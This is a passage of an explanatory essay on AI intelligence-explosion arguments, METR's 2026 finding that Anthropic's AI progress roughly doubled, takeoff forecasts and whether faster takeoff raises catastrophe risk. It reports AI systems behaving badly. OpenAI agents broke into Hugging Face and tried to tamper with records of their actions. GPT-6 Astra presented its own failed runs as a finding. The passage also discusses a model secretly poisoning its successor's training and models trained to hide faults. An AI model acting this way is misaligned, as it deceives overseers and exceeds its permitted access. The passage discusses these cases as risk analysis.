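AI also needs data to learn from, and the supply of human-written text may limit progress after 2028. Developers are therefore increasingly training models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. AI research suits this method well because an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the change helped. An equivalent experiment in biology may take weeks and give an unclear answer.

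An acceleration could therefore be confined to certain fields, which Cunningham and colleagues think is more likely in the near term. AI might improve very rapidly at software, mathematics and making its own training more efficient, but slowly at work with no clear test of success. Such an AI would still not be superintelligent.

Even within AI research, some parts may improve much faster than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, but the gains would then stop. This limited improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", might at first look just like the start of an explosion.

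Tasks that only people can do would also limit how much AI could speed up research. If people had to do a tenth of the work in each research project, projects could finish at most ten times faster than before, even if AI did the rest instantly. If AI learned to do half of the remaining human work, the limit would rise to twenty times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model. Efficiency improvements let the same computers do more of the work AI can already do, while capability improvements reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If one kind of task can't easily replace another, efficiency alone soon stops helping much. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

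Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite some tasks being hard to automate. But they say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. The standard model avoids this problem by assuming that AI already does every task, so it is a poor guide to the period before that happens.

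Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every round of AI improving AI needed a new training run, rounds could not get much shorter than that. Growth might then resemble Solomonoff's example with the three-month minimum, but it would be faster if each round more than doubled efficiency.

Companies can shorten the wait for more capable AI by improving a model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to train a new model to the same level in less time. Nobody knows how much either could shorten it. The wait seems very likely to have some minimum length, so a true singularity doesn't seem very likely, but this does little to rule out a takeoff lasting a year or two.

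### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a sceptic about power-seeking AI, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would require implausibly fast and sustained growth. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping the number of components on a chip doubling at a steady rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

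This is good evidence that β is above zero, but the standard model already allows for that. Chips kept improving because the number of researchers kept rising, and a workforce of AI researchers could grow far faster than a human one. Whether it would grow fast enough depends on how λ compares with β, and we can't infer that for AI software from the history of chips.

Thorstad's strongest argument is that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Large experiments, long training runs and tasks that need people could each be the slowest part. The usual reply is that AI would find ways around them, such as learning more from smaller experiments. That is reasonable, but it is a prediction about research that nobody has done yet.

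Ord adds that physical limits would eventually stop any growth. Nearly everyone accepts this, so the disagreement is about how far away the limits are. An explosion that stopped when AI was a thousand times as efficient as today's could still change the world. But he warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence. It could stall much earlier, for example if neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, turned out to be far from the best possible design.

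Finally, Thorstad argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in ability. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has raised programs' ratings by a roughly constant number of points a year. If intelligence behaves the same way, even an explosion in computing power or efficiency might produce only steady improvement.

Ord's analysis suggests a reply to Thorstad's argument. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Steady progress in points is therefore exponential progress in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it is also a problem for those who expect an explosion, because their growth curves depend on the choice of scale too.

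### Naam's objection that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. But he argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that, on the best current data, this feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to check this. They ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power, and measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many different tests. Three numbers matter:

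- the returns to research effort, which they put at about 1, because software efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both been roughly tripling each year;
- the effect of efficiency on the index, which they put at about 6.5;
- the effect of each extra point on research effort, x, for which there is almost no evidence.

The loop sustains itself if these multiply to more than 1:

1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x has to be greater than about 0.15

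Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with its later model Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no benefit in February 2025. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

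That is much closer to the threshold than Naam suggests, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures give 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would need to be about three and a half to seven times stronger to reach the threshold. Much of the gap between Naam's conclusion and the more alarming one could therefore come from how much one trusts people's reports of their own productivity.

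The loop is probably getting stronger, which answers Naam better than any single estimate. An average since early 2025 includes months when AI was much less useful for research than it is now. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. Salvaggio reports that six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress in one. That looks like acceleration, though a doubled pace is not a self-sustaining loop.

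Naam also argues that real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, and some of his opponents agree. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A person can accept much of Naam's account of today's AI and still reject his forecast if they expect developers to fix those weaknesses soon.

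Naam still predicts that AI will improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, doubts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) that people worried about AI safety should focus on this question. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. Even if he is right, people would have fourteen years to prepare without an explosion and perhaps only two or three with one.

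## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research mainly from what the companies chose to publish. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company from the inside. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason.

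### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

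*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, such as fixing a program so that it gives the right output.

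| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores less informative. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration at Anthropic is well below twofold.

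METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, the acceleration therefore seems to come mostly from AI helping human researchers.

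Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can examine the AECI scores but must trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

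A few months earlier, Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring impression than its private figures supported. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubled pace.

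### A jump or a faster pace

A single unusually good model can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company's model scores usually rise 15 points a year, and one year a much larger model adds an extra 15. A line through that year's scores would show progress at twice the usual pace, even if the next year's gain were only 15 points.

Anthropic's Mythos models might have had this effect. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong forum commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump when Mythos arrived. Progress after the jump was still about 1.6 times as fast as before it, or 1.7 times after allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model. The commenter guesses that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, and also notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as a major factor.

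Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the scores of its unreleased models rule this out. Even a commenter's alternative reading needs a steeper slope as well as a jump, so some acceleration is likely. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, and the error bars are wide enough to fit several different trajectories.

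### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling researchers' output

If AI doubled every researcher's output, AI progress as a whole would speed up by much less than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this to argue that METR's finding is a much bigger deal than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

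1. AI improves through more training compute and through better software. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software has to supply the whole increase. If each source used to provide half of all progress, software progress has to triple for the total to double (1 + 1 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
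2. Better software requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more labour, and Cotra guesses that the increase now needed is about tenfold.

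Cotra compares a tenfold increase in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The first two steps also work in reverse. The table shows how much overall progress would speed up for several claimed gains in researchers' output, assuming training compute and software previously contributed equally to progress.

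| Who reported the gain | Researchers' output | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers in METR's survey, low end | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Technical workers in METR's survey, high end | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic's engineers | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, high end | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

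Only the last row is consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra finds the polls surprisingly close to her own estimate, but METR gave them limited weight because staff had put little thought into their answers.

Her tenfold estimate also assumes that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had a weight of only one-third, tripling software progress would take 27 times as much labour (3³ = 27). Such a large increase is hard to reconcile with AI that still can't do the most important work alone. Someone who thinks computing power is the main constraint on research therefore has a reason to suspect that METR's figure, or the share of it attributed to AI, is too high.

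### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research work AI does at different levels of automation over time. Benjamin Todd, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the share of work handed to AI is an uncertain guide to the speed of research, because the tasks left to people can still hold up a project.

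The amount of code researchers write raises a similar problem. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to use the growth in Anthropic's code to estimate how much faster its researchers work, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One reader replied that if coding used to take half a researcher's time and the other half could not speed up, useful code could at most double. A larger rise would mean either that the other work had sped up too or that much of the new code added little. Another reader's team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

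In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

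OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often AI agents complete research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

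These are large gains in seven months, but a 35% success rate is still far too low for long projects. If a project needed five tasks of four to eight hours, and success at one didn't affect the next, agents would complete all five without help about once in 190 attempts (0.35⁵ ≈ 0.5%). In practice, a person steps in when something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

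OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the researchers' computing power had grown substantially too, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

The cost of AI could become another limit. The LessWrong commenter dprkay calculates from an OpenAI graph that daily AI spending by a researcher in the top tenth doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500. dprkay thinks that even if the true cost is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

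### The gap between test scores and usable work

METR's figures mostly concern tasks with clear answers, and AI does noticeably worse when people judge its work as they would a colleague's. In the November round of Epoch AI's tests on its own office work, Hong found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Models with similar index scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

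A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the requirements, not that AI can take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A mistake like this could lead an AI research team to study an effect that doesn't exist.

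A small improvement in the quality of AI's work can have a large effect when it brings the work up to the required standard. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI research could change in the same way, with each improvement having little visible effect until the work no longer needs checking.

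AI agents' success rate is low but rising rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the test's launch produced work as good as a paid professional's on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Part of that increase came from better software around the model.

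Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is also becoming harder to tell how fast AI is improving. Once a model gets nearly every question on a test right, the test can't measure further gains, so scores may understate progress. Scores may overstate progress when a model has been trained on problems that resemble the test.

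Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids these problems but introduces others. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

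Revenue is a less subjective measure, but it can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth had.

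### Forecasts from METR's figures

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year.

Whether it comes that soon depends on how much progress AI must make before the pace doubles again. Suppose AI is now improving at twice the old rate, and the rate doubles each time AI makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The doublings would then take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, all within one year. If each doubling instead takes two old years' worth of progress, as the latest one roughly may have, they would all fit into two years. If each doubling takes much more progress than the last, progress never runs away. We can't tell from a single doubling which pattern AI will follow.

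Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project translate METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. One way to get this figure is to treat AI's share as 80% of a doubling in proportional terms (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

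| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and learning from experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in researchers' self-reported gains from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit that each point on the capability index brings to research | July or December 2027 |
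| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Their overall forecast for that milestone is 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same capability index or on Anthropic's reports about itself. An error in either could shift several dates at once. The February 2027 date also comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the model left out whatever caused the speed-up, these runs may match November 2026 by coincidence and be wrong about 2027. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the estimated arrival moved later.

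All of the forecasts assume that developers don't deliberately slow down. The straight-line method is more cautious than Cotra's extrapolation because it doesn't depend on further acceleration, but it does depend on AI's research taste continuing to improve at the recent rate. Epoch's tests give reason to doubt that it will, because models did worst on the kind of judgement that research taste requires. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic removed its analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

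The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's findings, and thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot had underestimated the earlier evidence. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

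The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described how AI might go from the first clumsy agents in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

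The results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. AI's contribution to software research was also behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

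Even the overall score of about 65% depends on how the forecasters combined their predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was slightly ahead of the trend from the forecasters' 2025 model, but well behind the trend on their published graph, which contained an error.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, METR's findings put AI's speed-up of research five months ahead of the same scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, and AI's contribution to research could be ahead of schedule while test scores and company valuations were behind. Still, such a large reversal within a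 year suggests the new dates could also move by years.

### What AI researchers thought a year earlier

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were in academia. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

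Most of the researchers interviewed expected AI to progress from helping with code to handling parts of a research project, and eventually to running whole projects by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. This may be because they see unreleased models and know more, or because they work among people who expect rapid progress. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

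The sample is too small and selective to represent the field. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. The team found candidates by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and through personal recommendations, which favored people already interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured. Even then, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems most useful for research to themselves.

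## Whether a faster takeoff makes catastrophe more likely

People usually fear a fast takeoff because it would leave too little time to make AI safe. Anthropic's chief executive came to this view in 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies have to pace the growth of AI's capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up (Amodei, 2026). But a slow takeoff has its own dangers, and some dangers that people blame on speed come from sudden jumps instead.

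### How speed could add risk

Suppose it takes three months to notice a safety problem, work out its cause, retrain the model and check the result. A ten-year takeoff allows 40 such rounds, and a one-year takeoff allows four. If AI is also improving at ten times today's pace, each round spans 30 months of progress at today's pace, so developers may be using a very different model by the time they have fixed the first one.

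This illustration assumes that repairs take equally long in both takeoffs. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up safety research too. If repairs also became ten times faster, each would take about nine days, and a one-year takeoff would again allow 40 rounds. So the danger depends on how fast AI improves relative to how fast people can make it safe.

Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI's capabilities more than it would speed up safety research, careful decisions inside companies or society's ability to respond. Capabilities could also advance faster than safety research because of how companies divide their computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of takeoff, assumes that a company going at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety.

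Some defences also depend on physical work that AI can't speed up much. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly software, so they could keep pace, but a hospital might still need weeks to approve and install a fix that an AI wrote in minutes.

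Another danger is that if AI does most AI research, a misaligned model could secretly "poison" the training of its successor, which could do the same to the next. People who no longer did the research would have fewer chances to notice, and would gradually lose the expertise to do so. Because this danger comes from automation, it could also arise in a slow takeoff, but people would have longer to catch it.

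A faster takeoff also makes a head start more valuable, because a lead of a few months then amounts to much more progress. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Other countries might expect this and attack first.

A faster takeoff would not automatically lead to catastrophe. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) breaks the route from a rapid rise in intelligence to catastrophe into six conditions, all of which have to hold. For example, the AI needs enough knowledge and enough control over the world, as well as superintelligence. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all six holding would be only about 26% (0.8⁶). But some routes to catastrophe skip the early conditions. An AI that already controls weapons may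 not need an intelligence explosion to do great harm.

### Risks that build up over time

A faster takeoff could make catastrophe more or less likely, because takeoff may involve two kinds of risk. Each new level of AI capability could bring a new danger, which is a reason to go slowly and test each level before moving to the next. But if capable AI is dangerous for as long as it exists without good safeguards, a longer takeoff means longer exposure.

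Models of takeoff represent this exposure with a *hazard*, the rate at which risk builds up. With a constant monthly hazard h, the chance of catastrophe within t months is:

1 − e^(−h × t)

A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a related model, assumes that an 18-month takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Spreading that risk evenly gives a hazard of about 7.7% a month. The table shows what would happen if takeoff lasted twice as long.

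| Length of takeoff | Monthly hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 7.7% | 75% |
| 36 months | 7.7% | 94% |
| 36 months | Half as high | 75% |
| 36 months | A quarter as high | 50% |

Doubling the length of takeoff therefore reduces the risk only if it cuts the monthly hazard by more than half. That could happen if most of the danger comes from new capabilities, since a slower takeoff brings fewer of them each month and leaves more time to prepare for each. The monthly hazard also depends on how people use the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to thinking of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds.

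*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets the chance of catastrophe at 40% under stricter safety rules, which it models as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. But both the 75% and the 40% are the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence that a slower takeoff is safer.

Faster progress could reduce the total risk if it got the world through a dangerous period sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner of a "time of perils", when people can build weapons capable of ending civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster economic growth raises the risk in the short term but could shorten this period. The argument applies to AI only if superintelligence would end the danger, which a misaligned superintelligence would not do.

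### Small steps and many developers

A slow takeoff may have no obvious moment at which to stop and check for catastrophic risk, because each model is only slightly more capable than the previous one, and that one did no great harm. Two earlier projects did have such a moment. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Scientists later checked whether CERN's particle collider could destroy the Earth.

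If takeoff consists of 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 63%, but anyone who considers only the next step sees a 99% chance that it will be fine. Each uneventful step may also make the people who gave warnings look more alarmist. However, small steps let developers compare each new model with one they already understand, which may make the risk at each step much lower than the risk of a large jump.

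A slow takeoff also gives more developers time to build dangerous systems. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months. In a ten-year takeoff, all these companies could have similar AI for most of the decade, and others could join them. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the chance that at least one made one would be about 40%. Competition could also raise each developer's risk, because a company that stopped to fix a problem might lose customers to one that didn't.

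### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their society without any AI trying to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves in small steps. In outline, their argument is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
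2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at this work, competition pushes companies and states to replace them.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. Losing influence over one institution makes it harder for people to keep influence over the others.
5. People could eventually become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to the point of extinction.

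The first step is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people. Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and even dictators need soldiers. For the third step, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxes from citizens and can be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly.

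Solving the problem in one part of society could make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People could still buy food, but they would rely on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes. Strikes would put little pressure on the government, and AI-run policing could stop protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but have little say, from a worse one, in which they can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither requires a misaligned AI in the usual sense, since every system could do exactly what its owner asked. Making each AI obedient would therefore not be enough to prevent either outcome.

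*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route. Kasirzadeh contrasts *decisive* risk, in which a sudden event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and AI-powered networks of hacked devices attack power grids. A society in that condition might not recover from a shock it could once have survived.

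The main objection to both accounts, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political opposition. That is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. She also expects citizens to resist surveillance, but in her account this leads governments to watch them more closely.

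Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Such upheaval could stop a gradual loss of influence or start a conflict that is itself dangerous.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. This argument seems more convincing for the later stages than for the early ones. While governments still need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, organised opposition has real power, and a slow takeoff gives it time to form. A fast takeoff could replace people just as thoroughly while leaving them less time to object. The possibility of gradual disempowerment is therefore a poor reason to prefer a fast takeoff, even though it is a good reason not to assume that a slow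 one is safe.

### Whether early problems would serve as warnings

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed affects who works on AI safety problems as well as how long they have. In a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was before the takeoff, so most of the research has to come from people who are already worried about it. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems show many of the same problems first. Companies then work on those problems for commercial reasons, and the worried researchers can concentrate on what the companies are likely to miss. Shlegeris expected companies to decide on their own to try the simpler safety methods, such as using one AI to help people check another's answers.

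John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, agreed that many problems would appear early in a slow takeoff, but thought developers would train AI to hide them. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to earn high ratings. This rewards answers that look good, whether or not they are. For example, a model that writes faulty programs could earn better ratings by fixing the faults or by making them harder to spot. Companies also have more reason to fix faults that customers notice than ones that nobody sees. If Wentworth is right, the danger may be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

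Shlegeris replied that people would notice slight misalignment in products they used every day, as many had with Facebook's news feed, which maximized clicks in ways that annoyed its users. He added that small catastrophes would also make the danger more obvious. Wentworth answered that Facebook would change its feed once customers complained. He worried instead about problems that people didn't notice or didn't trace to their cause.

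The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence for each side. People discovered a serious failure long before superintelligence, and Chan and colleagues also cite incident reports from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. This is the kind of early warning Shlegeris expected. But OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, and more capable agents might have succeeded. The attempt doesn't show that training taught OpenAI's agents to hide problems, which was Wentworth's fear, but we can't tell how common hidden failures are by counting the ones people found.

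The lessons from early warnings would also have to apply to later systems. A company might fix a driverless car's mistakes with hundreds of small adjustments, none of which would help make a superintelligence safe. Safety research also takes time, and adding researchers won't always speed it up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. If the work takes five years, a three-year takeoff is too short even if every problem appears on the first day.

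### Whether a slow takeoff prevents domination

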